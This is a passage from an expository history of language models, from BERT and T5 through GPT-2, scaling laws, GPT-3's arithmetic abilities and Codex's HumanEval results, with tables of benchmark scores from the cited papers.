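On GLUE, BERT-Large scored 80.5 and GPT-1 scored 72.8. The models differed in size and training as well as reading direction. BERT-Large had about three times as many parameters as GPT-1, and both BERT models were trained on four times as much text, with four times as many words in each batch. BERT-Base was the same size as GPT-1 and scored 79.6 to GPT-1's 75.1 in the BERT paper's own average, which leaves out one problematic GLUE task.

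Devlin and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they pretrained several versions of BERT-Base on the same data and fine-tuned them in the same way.

| Version of BERT-Base | MNLI | Paraphrases (MRPC) | Sentiment (SST-2) | SQuAD, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Without next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Next-word prediction with a causal mask, no next-sentence prediction | 82.1 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
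| The same, with a two-way recurrent layer added for fine-tuning | 82.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

The effect of direction is the difference between the second and third rows, which is half a point for sentiment, nearly two points for MNLI and about ten for SQuAD. Part of the SQuAD gap arises because, under a causal mask, the vector for a passage word contains no information about the words after it, which makes it hard to judge where an answer starts. Adding a layer that runs in both directions, without pretraining it, closed about two-thirds of that gap. The added layer did not reduce the nine-point drop on paraphrases, although that task has only about 3,600 training examples.

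Larger models also performed better. Devlin and colleagues trained six, with 3 to 24 layers. From the smallest to the largest, perplexity on hidden words fell from 5.84 to 3.23, and accuracy rose at every step, from 77.9% to 86.6% on MNLI and from 79.8% to 87.8% on paraphrase detection. They had not assumed that accuracy would rise. Earlier studies with frozen features had found mixed benefits from larger pretrained models, and a few thousand labelled examples might seem too few for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters.

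### RoBERTa: the same exercise for longer

In July 2019, Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook and the University of Washington showed in *RoBERTa* that BERT's training had stopped far too early. They kept BERT-Large's architecture but used ten times as much text and batches of about 8,000 sequences instead of 256. They also chose new words to hide each time a sequence came up. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020) reported in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* that BERT trained on 137 billion tokens and RoBERTa on about 16 times as many. The BERT figure may be too high, because BERT trained on sequences of 128 tokens, not 512, for 90% of its steps.

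RoBERTa reached 90.2% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 86.6% for BERT-Large. Most of the gain came before Liu and colleagues added any text. Trained on roughly the same data as BERT, but with larger batches and more passes over the data, RoBERTa already reached 89.0%. Adding more text raised accuracy to 89.3%, and training five times longer raised it to 90.2%.

They also dropped next-sentence prediction. A model of BERT-Base's size scored 84.0% on MNLI with it, and 84.7% without it when each input was a continuous run of full sentences. This contradicts the BERT paper, where removing the exercise lowered scores. Liu and colleagues suggested that the earlier test may have removed the exercise but still split each input into two separate pieces, which deprived the model of long continuous text.

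### T5: hidden spans, and every task as text

BERT and RoBERTa classify text or point to parts of it. Raffel and colleagues at Google wanted one model that could also translate and summarise, so they went back to the full encoder-decoder and gave every task the same form, text in and text out. For translation, the input is "translate English to German: That is good." and the model has to write "Das ist gut." For MNLI, it writes "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". One GLUE task is to rate how similar two sentences are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model writes out a number such as "2.6". They named the model T5, for Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer.

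T5's pretraining exercise, span corruption, hides runs of words instead of single ones. In one of the paper's examples, the original sentence is "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." With "for inviting" and "last" hidden, the encoder receives "Thank you (gap 1) me to your party (gap 2) week." and the decoder has to write "(gap 1) for inviting (gap 2) last (end)". A single marker replaces each run, so the model also has to predict how many words are missing. This is a form of masked-word prediction, but the decoder writes its answer one token at a time with a causal mask, so T5 can generate text easily, unlike BERT.

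#### Comparing the exercises

Raffel and colleagues tested one design choice at a time. They pretrained each model on 34 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned it. The next table compares three ways of arranging attention, each with two training exercises. SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE. The SQuAD column counts only exact matches.

| Attention | Exercise | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
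|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Hidden words | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Encoder and decoder | Next word | 79.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 |
| Single stack, input fully visible | Hidden words | 81.8 | 78.9 | 68.1 |
| Single stack, input fully visible | Next word | 79.7 | 76.9 | 64.9 |
| Single stack, causal mask throughout | Hidden words | 74.7 | 61.1 | 55.0 |
| Single stack, causal mask throughout | Next word | 73.8 | 53.8 | 56.5 |

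Training models to fill in hidden words gave better results than training them to predict the next word in nearly every comparison. On SuperGLUE, however, the fully causal model did slightly better with next-word prediction, although the paper describes the advantage of hidden words as universal. Most of the differences are much larger than chance variation. Across ten repeat runs of the first model, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 on GLUE and 0.4 on SuperGLUE.

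The causal mask on the input affected performance more than the choice of training task. With next-word prediction as the task, letting the model use the whole input at once raised its SQuAD score from 53.8 to 76.9. Training the fully causal model to fill in hidden words instead raised the score only to 61.1. The popular contrast between BERT and GPT does not separate these two differences. The test favoured tasks in which a fine-tuned model classifies or extracts text, and its models had at most 220 million parameters. Researchers later ran such comparisons on much larger models, including in 2025 and 2026.

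Changing the details of the hidden-word exercise had little effect. Hiding 10%, 15% or 25% of the tokens gave similar results, and hiding 50% lowered the GLUE score by two points. The only exercise that did badly was putting shuffled words back in order. It led to a GLUE score of 73.2, still well above the 66.2 of a model with no pretraining. Pretraining made almost no difference to translation into French, where labelled data was plentiful.

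#### Up to 11 billion parameters

Raffel and colleagues then tested how best to use four times as much computation. Training the same model for four times as long raised the SuperGLUE score from 71.4 to 74.7. Training a model twice the size for twice as long raised it to 77.2, and training one four times the size for the original number of steps raised it to 78.0. For the final models, they increased both the model size and the amount of training data, which reached about a trillion tokens. COPA, in the last column, is a SuperGLUE task in which the model chooses the more likely cause or effect from two options, so guessing gives 50%.

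| Parameters of T5 | GLUE | SuperGLUE | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 77.4 | 63.3 | 46.0 |
| 220 million | 82.7 | 76.2 | 71.2 |
| 770 million | 86.4 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| 3 billion | 88.5 | 86.4 | 92.0 |
| 11 billion | 90.3 | 88.9 | 94.8 |

The largest model came close to the human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE. The smallest did no better than guessing on COPA, so in that narrow sense the ability appeared with size, though it then grew steadily as the models got larger. These scores do not show the effect of text prediction alone, because the final models also had labelled examples from the same tasks mixed into their pretraining and were then fine-tuned on each task. The 11-billion-parameter model set no records on translation, the task the architecture was built for. It scored 32.1 BLEU for English-German, behind a specialised system's 33.8. Raffel and colleagues thought this might be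 due to pretraining on English text alone.

### Facts in the parameters

If a sentence in the training data reads "Dante was born in Florence" and the program hides the last word, the model can lower its loss by storing the fact. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, checked how often BERT had stored such facts. They turned database entries into sentences with one gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and gave them to BERT without fine-tuning it.

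On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, BERT-Large's top guess was right 32.3% of the time. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would have scored 22.0%. A system trained to extract facts from text, with help in matching names, scored 33.8%. BERT scored highest, at 74.5%, on facts where each subject has its own single answer, such as the capitals of countries. The test covered only single-token answers, which excluded most people's names.

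Critics soon showed that BERT could give a right answer without having stored the fact. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, found that BERT often relied on how a name looked, predicting for example that someone with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that it tended to complete "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with the same word, "fly". Carroll had similarly complained that nearby words can be enough to fill a gap in a cloze test.

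The probe could also miss facts that BERT had stored. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2020) raised accuracy on the Wikidata facts from 31.1% to 39.6% just by rewording the sentences. A score from such a test can therefore be higher or lower than the share of the facts a model has stored.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) fine-tuned T5 to answer quiz questions with no passage to consult. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion. Further pretraining, in which the hidden words were always names and dates, raised the largest model's accuracy to 60.5%.

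Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that around 30% of the test questions in three popular collections had a near-copy among the training questions. On one of these collections, Natural Questions, the best T5 model answered 36.6% of the test questions correctly. It got 77.2% of the near-copies right, but only 9.4% of the questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in fine-tuning. Much of the model's apparent recall on Natural Questions therefore came from the fine-tuning questions rather than from pretraining on web text.

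### Planned and unplanned abilities

BERT and T5 became famous almost entirely for abilities their developers had planned. The developers chose sentence classification and answering questions about a passage as target tasks, collected labelled examples and fine-tuned the models on them. People were surprised by how well one pretrained model worked for so many tasks.

Factual recall is a less clear case. Neither BERT nor T5 had a separate training objective for it, and BERT could recall some facts without fine-tuning. But Raffel and colleagues wrote that pretraining should supply general knowledge, such as the fact that a tuba is too large for most backpacks, so factual recall can hardly have surprised them. It also did not appear suddenly, at least in T5, where quiz scores rose with each increase in size.

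These evaluations did not include arithmetic or programming, and exam questions came later, when other researchers fine-tuned T5 into a system called UnifiedQA. T5 would have been especially unlikely to write working code because of how Raffel and colleagues cleaned its web text. They removed every page that contained a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in programming languages and rare in ordinary prose. They also kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, which few lines of code do.

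## 2019 and 2020: next-word prediction at larger scale, and the first arithmetic

BERT and T5 learned their tasks from labelled examples. GPT-1 had shown faint signs of doing a few tasks without any, by predicting the next word. In 2019 and 2020 OpenAI built much larger next-word models, partly to find out how much they could do without labelled examples.

### Any task as text to continue

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argue that next-word prediction can cover many tasks. A system for a single task has to learn p(output | input), while a system for many tasks needs p(output | input, task) because it also has to know which task to do. People can describe a task in words, so the task, input and output can all go in one string of text, such as "translate to french" followed by an English text and its French translation. The model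 can then produce the output by ordinary next-word prediction, without a new output layer.

Next-word prediction already covers such strings. Supervised translation training lowers the loss on the French tokens only, while language-model training lowers it on every token, including the French ones. A model that predicted all of the text as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible, though training may not get close to that point. In early experiments on neatly formatted tasks, large models learned this way, but much more slowly than with direct supervision.

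Web pages contain demonstrations of tasks such as translation, though rarely in a neat format. One page in the training data quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A model that can predict the French word will have a lower loss on that token. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to recognise and perform such tasks because doing so improves its predictions.

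Next-word prediction also trains a model on more predictions from each text. In a sequence of 512 tokens, BERT predicts about 77, while a next-word model predicts 511. The extra predictions did not lead to better fine-tuned models in the T5 comparisons, so the main argument for next-word prediction was what a model could do without fine-tuning.

### GPT-2

The team trained four models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and named the largest GPT-2. The training text was about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. The team left out Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

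To get a translation, OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-2 several pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. They called this zero-shot because the model's parameters do not change, but it is few-shot by the definitions OpenAI adopted a year later. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5.

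GPT-2's developers said that even these scores surprised them, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data. When they searched the remaining data for French, they found only 10 megabytes, about 1/500 of the amount used in earlier work on translation without paired sentences.

On Natural Questions, again with a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-2 answered 4.1% of questions correctly. The smallest of the four models did no better than a program that gives the most common answer to each type of question, which scores 1%. Systems that search a collection of documents scored 30 to 50%. GPT-2 was more often right when it gave its answer a high probability, and 63% of its top 1% of answers by probability were correct. However, it also gave a probability of 59% to the wrong answer that California is the largest US state by land area. Radford tried 100 of the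 questions and got 14 right.

To get GPT-2 to summarize a news article, the team added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") to the end of the text. The resulting summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap with human ones, compared with 15.0 without the cue. A few characters of text could therefore switch the model to a different task, but it did that task badly, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

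GPT-2 did best at answering questions about a passage included in its input, with an F1 score of 55 compared with 89 for humans. But it often answered a "who" question with any name from the passage. Radford and colleagues judged its performance without fine-tuning "far from use-able" in practice. They still had reason to continue, because scores tended to rise with model size and even the largest model was still improving on its training text when they stopped training it.

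### A formula for the loss

How much would a larger model help? Kaplan and colleagues trained next-word transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss L followed a power law in each measure of scale, provided the others were not holding the model back:

L(x) = (x_c / x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters, training tokens or operations, and x_c and α are constants fitted to the results.

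| x | x_c | α | Effect of a tenfold increase on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (without the lookup table) | 8.8×10¹³ | 0.076 | × 0.84 |
| Training tokens | 5.4×10¹³ | 0.095 | × 0.80 |
| Training compute, spent in the best way | 2.7×10²⁸ operations | 0.050 | × 0.89 |

Doubling the number of parameters, for example, multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. The shape of the network mattered far less. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

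The third law can be used to estimate a model's loss before training. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1×10²³ operations. With a hundredth of that compute, the formula gives a loss of (2.7×10²⁸ / 3.1×10²¹)^0.05, or about 2.2 nats. With the full amount, it gives (2.7×10²⁸ / 3.1×10²³)^0.05, or about 1.8. A hundred times more compute should therefore lower the perplexity from about 9 to about 6. When Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3, they extended the trend by roughly this factor and found only small deviations from it.

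A pure power law cannot hold forever, because it would take the loss below the irreducible part. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such fits as local descriptions of the data, not universal laws. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the laws held. They noticed that two of their formulas contradicted each other at around 9×10²³ operations, where the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, though their estimate of it was uncertain by a factor of ten either way. Training GPT-3 later the same year took over a third of that number of operations.

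The contradiction arose because they recommended adding so little data as compute grew. They advised a developer with ten times as much compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Other laboratories took the advice, and most of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

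### The correction: more text per parameter

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, redid the analysis at DeepMind with over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment they fixed a compute budget and trained models of many sizes with it, so that a larger model saw fewer tokens. At each of nine budgets, one size gave the lowest loss, and larger and smaller models both did worse. They also fitted a formula for the loss with N parameters and D training tokens:

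L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for a limited model and the third is the penalty for limited training text. Since compute is about 6ND, a fixed budget forces a trade between the two penalties. Setting the slope to zero shows that the loss is lowest where αA / N^α = βB / D^β. If α and β are equal, this simplifies to

D / N = (B / A)^(1/α)

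which does not depend on the budget, so parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives an example with α at 0.35 and B at 2.85 times A. The best ratio is then 2.85^(1/0.35), or about 20 tokens per parameter.

With ten times the compute, a developer should make both the model and the training text about 3.2 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally shrinks toward the end of a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all runs and took losses from the middle of long runs, where the steps were still large. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* later traced much of the gap to Kaplan's team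 leaving the lookup table out of the parameter count, which distorts results for small models.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better in every part of a large and varied collection, and its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was lower, at 7.16 compared with 7.75. It also did better on most other tests, including exam questions, though it was trained on four times as much text, which may have included more of the test material. These were also the only two runs at that scale, but if Kaplan's recipe had been right, a smaller model would have been very unlikely to outperform one four times its size.

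By the new rule, a model of GPT-3's size needed about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times what GPT-3 was trained on. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute would have been enough to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which should have reached a lower loss. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups have also found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, but that one of them found that a lower ratio of tokens to parameters is best for higher-quality text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model costs less to run.

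### Why the laws do not predict abilities

All of these formulas predict the average loss over ordinary text, and an ability can matter a great deal to users while hardly affecting that average. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum. If the model's probability for those tokens rises from 0.001 to nearly 1, its average loss falls by 6.9 millionths of a nat. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point, almost 3,000 times as much. A model could therefore go from failing at addition to mastering it without a visible change in the loss curve.

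"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. It compared this to economic growth, whose smooth curve does not show the particular inventions behind it. Researchers had to train the larger models and test them to learn whether a lower loss brought new abilities.

### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. All eight had the same 300 billion training tokens, so differences between them reflect model size and the compute that goes with it. Up to the seventh, each model is at most about three times as large as the one before, but the eighth is over 13 times as large as the seventh, so any improvement at the top looks steeper in a list of results.

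About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team removed duplicates and kept the pages most similar to text they considered good. The rest came from pages linked on Reddit, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. They drew on the better sources more often, so the models were trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on less than half of the Common Crawl text. About 7% of the words were not English.

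In the few-shot tests, a program picked the solved examples at random, and the whole prompt had to fit into 2,048 tokens. Such examples can help on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. The passages are chosen so that people can guess the word only if they have read the whole passage. GPT-2 tended to give words that continued the sentence sensibly but could not end it, because nothing in its input showed that the sentence had to stop there. Brown and colleagues instead wrote each example as a sentence with a blank, followed by the missing word. Accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4% with several, though a single example lowered it to 72.5%. With this format, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 42.7% to 22.0% even with several examples.

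The table compares GPT-3 with GPT-2 on the tasks where GPT-2 had been weakest.

| Task | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French, BLEU | 5 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Natural Questions, % correct | 4.1 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |

The largest GPT-3 model was about 117 times the size of GPT-2, but its training text was also larger and included far more French, so size alone does not explain the gains in translation. Comparing the eight GPT-3 models gives better evidence of the effect of size, because they were all trained on the same text. Their translation scores rose steadily with size.

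Fine-tuned models remained well ahead on many tasks. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT-Large at 69.0 but far below the largest T5 at 88.9. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that the causal mask was a handicap in tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. They chose next-word prediction because it makes generating text and computing probabilities straightforward. They did not train a masked-word model for comparison, so their results cannot show whether one of the same size would have had GPT-3's abilities.

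Published test questions can also appear in a model's training text. The team had meant to remove them all, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much, so they rescored the models on only the questions that shared no run of 13 words with the training text. Most scores hardly changed, though the team marked two sets of results as doubtful.

### Ten tests of arithmetic

Brown and colleagues used a program to generate arithmetic problems instead of using published tests. Each of the ten tests consisted of 2,000 random problems posed in words, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" For the two-digit tests, the program drew both numbers from 0 to 99 with equal probability, so some had only one digit. The tests with more digits worked the same way. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. The few-shot prompts contained 50 solved problems.

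| Test | Example | GPT-3 (175 billion) | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 98 + 45 | 100% | 55.5% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 34 − 53 | 98.9% | about half |
| Three-digit addition | 556 + 497 | 80.2% | under 10% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 509 − 488 | 94.2% | under 10% |
| Four-digit addition | 9923 + 617 | 25 to 26% | under 10% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 6209 − 3365 | 25 to 26% | under 10% |
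| Five-digit addition | 65360 + 16204 | 9 to 10% | under 10% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 40649 − 78746 | 9 to 10% | under 10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 95 × 45 | 29.2% | under 10% |
| Three one-digit numbers, two operations | 6 + (4 × 8) | 21.3% | under 10% |

Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to do arithmetic, and the smaller models could barely do it. On two-digit addition, the few-shot scores of the eight models, from smallest to largest, were 2.0%, 4.1%, 3.5%, 4.5%, 8.9%, 11.9%, 55.5% and 100%. The score rose from 11.9% to 55.5% between the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, so the wide gap in size between the two largest models cannot explain the whole jump. On three-digit addition, the steep rise came later, from 0.9% at 6.7 billion parameters to 8.4% at 13 billion and 80.2% at 175 billion. Scoring that gives no credit for almost correct answers can exaggerate such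 jumps, so other researchers later rescored GPT-3's arithmetic.

Scores also depended on how many solved problems the prompt included. With none, GPT-3 scored 76.9% on two-digit addition and 34.2% on three-digit addition; with one, it scored 99.6% and 65.5%. The 13-billion-parameter model did better on two-digit addition with one example (73.0%) than with 50 (55.5%), so "about half the time" understates what it could do.

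GPT-3's accuracy on addition fell from 100% with two-digit numbers to under 10% with five-digit numbers, so it had not learned a method, such as column addition, that it could apply reliably to longer numbers.

### Could GPT-3 have memorised the answers?

GPT-3's perfect score on two-digit addition is weak evidence that it calculates, because it could have memorized the answers. The numbers from 0 to 99 form only 10,000 ordered pairs. Many of their sums must occur on the web, and a table of all the answers would take up a tiny part of the model's 175 billion parameters. Three-digit addition is a better test because it has a million possible problems.

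Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems, looking for each addition problem in the forms "A + B =" and "A plus B". They found 17 of the 2,000 addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. Even if GPT-3 had recalled all 17 sums, they would account for 0.85 percentage points of its 80.2% accuracy on these addition problems.

Two exact patterns leave a lot out. As described, the search would not find:

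- the same numbers in the opposite order, as in "497 + 556 =";
- other wordings, such as "the sum of 556 and 497";
- numbers written as words, or with a currency sign in front;
- sums set out in columns, and tables or invoices in which two entries happen to have their total below them;
- the related subtraction, "1053 − 497 = 556", which contains the same fact.

The true number of matches was therefore probably higher than 17, perhaps several times higher. But GPT-3 solved about 1,600 of the 2,000 problems. It seems very unlikely that it did so by recalling whole problems, because the search would have to have missed about 99 of every 100 that were in the training text, and the text would have to contain most of the million possible sums.

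The smaller models' results do little to show whether the largest model learned to add or memorized the answers. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on the same text and failed at three-digit addition, but larger models also memorize more facts, so its failure is consistent with both explanations.

Brown and colleagues report that when GPT-3 got a sum wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1. In 556 + 497, for example, not carrying from the units to the tens gives 1,043 instead of 1,053. A model that works digit by digit is more likely to make this mistake than one that looks up whole answers. However, they did not count how often it happened, and a model that estimated an answer from similar sums it had seen might also be off by exactly ten.

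The search also could not rule out that GPT-3 had memorized smaller pieces of the problems. A child who adds 556 and 497 recalls that 6 and 7 make 13, then applies a rule for carrying. GPT-3 could have learned one-digit sums and some imperfect way of combining them from the web, which would count as calculation even though every piece came from the training text. Researchers later used other methods to decide between these possibilities. They checked whether models do better on numbers that are common in their training text, and traced how models add inside the network.

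## 2020 and 2021: code from a model that was not trained to program

The GPT-3 paper tested arithmetic but not programming, and users discovered that the model could write code when they tried it. In July 2020 Sharif Shameem, head of the small software company Debuild, posted a demonstration of a tool built on GPT-3. He typed "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons" and the tool built the page, Business Insider reported. The game programmer John Carmack called the discovery "almost accidental" (quoted in Fanatical Futurist, 2020).

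OpenAI's staff had noticed the same thing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) recall that in their early experiments GPT-3 wrote simple Python programs from docstrings, the plain-English descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function. They called the ability rudimentary, but it excited them because nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code. According to The New York Times' *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code* (2021), the ability surprised even the researchers who built the model. OpenAI collected the code for a specialised model in May 2020, two months before Shameem's demonstration, so it had either acted quickly or already been planning one.

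Getting a program by describing it to a general text model was new, but software that completes code already existed. One programmer, writing in *Fun with GPT-3* (adamj.eu, 2020), had already spent about a year using TabNine, a tool based on GPT-2 that could finish whole lines.

The model probably learned to write code from ordinary web pages, which contain demonstrations of programming as well as of translation. A programming tutorial states a task and then gives the code for it, and a forum page shows a question followed by its answer. T5's training data excluded pages with curly brackets, but the GPT-3 paper describes no such rule.

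Chen and colleagues found it hard to get their code model to describe a finished function, because docstrings normally come before the code. They had to train a separate model on examples with the docstring moved to the end. Some of its descriptions, such as "I just found this function online," were plainly imitations of real programmers.

### HumanEval: judging code by running it

To measure the ability, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In each, the model gets the first line of a Python function and a docstring, and has to write the rest. A program then runs the completed function on unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, which call it with chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer. The function must pass all of them.

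One of the easiest problems asks for a function that adds 1 to every element of a list, so [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. A correct solution needs only one line. The largest model in the study passed in 90% of its attempts. It passed in 17% of attempts at a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and in 0.5% of attempts at a function that undoes a simple cipher.

The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of their training code, already holds solutions to many published exercises. They chose not to score programs with BLEU, the translation score, because two correct programs can look quite different, and a single wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference solution. In their tests, wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. Unit tests can also miss errors, since a function can pass seven or eight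 of them and still fail on some other input.

Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, it can try the same problem many times. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples that all fail. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two pass. Of the C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of attempts, C(3, 2) = 3 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 1 the formula gives 2/5, the plain success rate. Calculating pass@2 from that rate as 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 0.64, which is too low. If there were a second problem that the model never solved,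 the average pass@2 over both problems would be 0.35. The study used 200 samples per problem and values of k up to 100.

A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 100 programs works. When tests are available, running them identifies a working program. Without tests, Chen and colleagues did best by choosing the sample whose tokens had the highest average log probability. This beat choosing at random but scored far below pass@100.

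### What happened when OpenAI added code

OpenAI's specialised model was Codex, a name the company reused in 2025 for a software agent. Chen and colleagues started from GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. They call this fine-tuning, but it ran for 100 billion tokens, a third as many as in GPT-3's pretraining.

The table compares Codex with GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two families of openly available next-word models. Their developers had pretrained them on the Pile, a mixed collection of text that was 8% code from GitHub.

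| Model | Parameters | Solved with 1 sample | Solved within 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 4.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

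The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures for two of these results, 11.4% for GPT-J and 70.2% for 100 samples from the largest Codex.

OpenAI's general models scored close to zero on HumanEval. The abstract's figure, "GPT-3 solves 0%", comes from a model with 12 billion parameters, while the GPT-3 that became famous had 175 billion. The result therefore doesn't show how reliable the model in the public demonstrations was. Those demonstrations are poor evidence too, because people tend to post the attempts that worked. GPT-3 could clearly write some short programs, but dependable results came only after developers deliberately added code to the training data.

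Chen and colleagues expected Codex to benefit from starting with a GPT model, which had already learned English. Models that started this way learned faster but ended up no better than models trained on code from scratch, which further weakens the link between general text and programming ability. Code files contain plenty of English in comments and docstrings, and 100 billion tokens were apparently enough to learn what the test required.

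A further round of training, on correct standalone functions that resembled the test problems, raised the largest model's score from 28.8% to 37.7%.

### Size and data

In some of these comparisons, training on code mattered far more than model size. A Codex model with 12 million parameters solved 2% of the problems, while a GPT model a thousand times larger solved none. The 300-million-parameter Codex beat GPT-J, which is 20 times its size. The models' training also differed in other ways, but it is hard to explain how the smaller models beat such larger ones without the effect of the code.

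Size still mattered a lot among models trained on the same code. The one-sample score rose about 14-fold from the smallest Codex to the largest. The loss on unseen code followed a power law, as it had for ordinary text, and each tenfold increase in parameters multiplied the loss by 0.74. Pass rates also rose smoothly, and even the smallest Codex could solve a few problems, so programming was not limited to large models when training included enough code.

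A larger general model did much better than OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter one. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin and colleagues (2021) at Google tested models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters. The pretraining data included web pages that mix text and code, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites, but no dedicated collection of source files. Their test, MBPP, has 974 short Python tasks for beginners. The largest model solved 58% when given a well-designed prompt with a few solved examples, counting a task as solved if any of many samples passed. Fine-tuning on a small set of similar tasks added about 10 percentage points across model sizes, and scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. MBPP and HumanEval scores are not directly comparable, but at 58%, the largest model's unplanned ability to program was not negligible.

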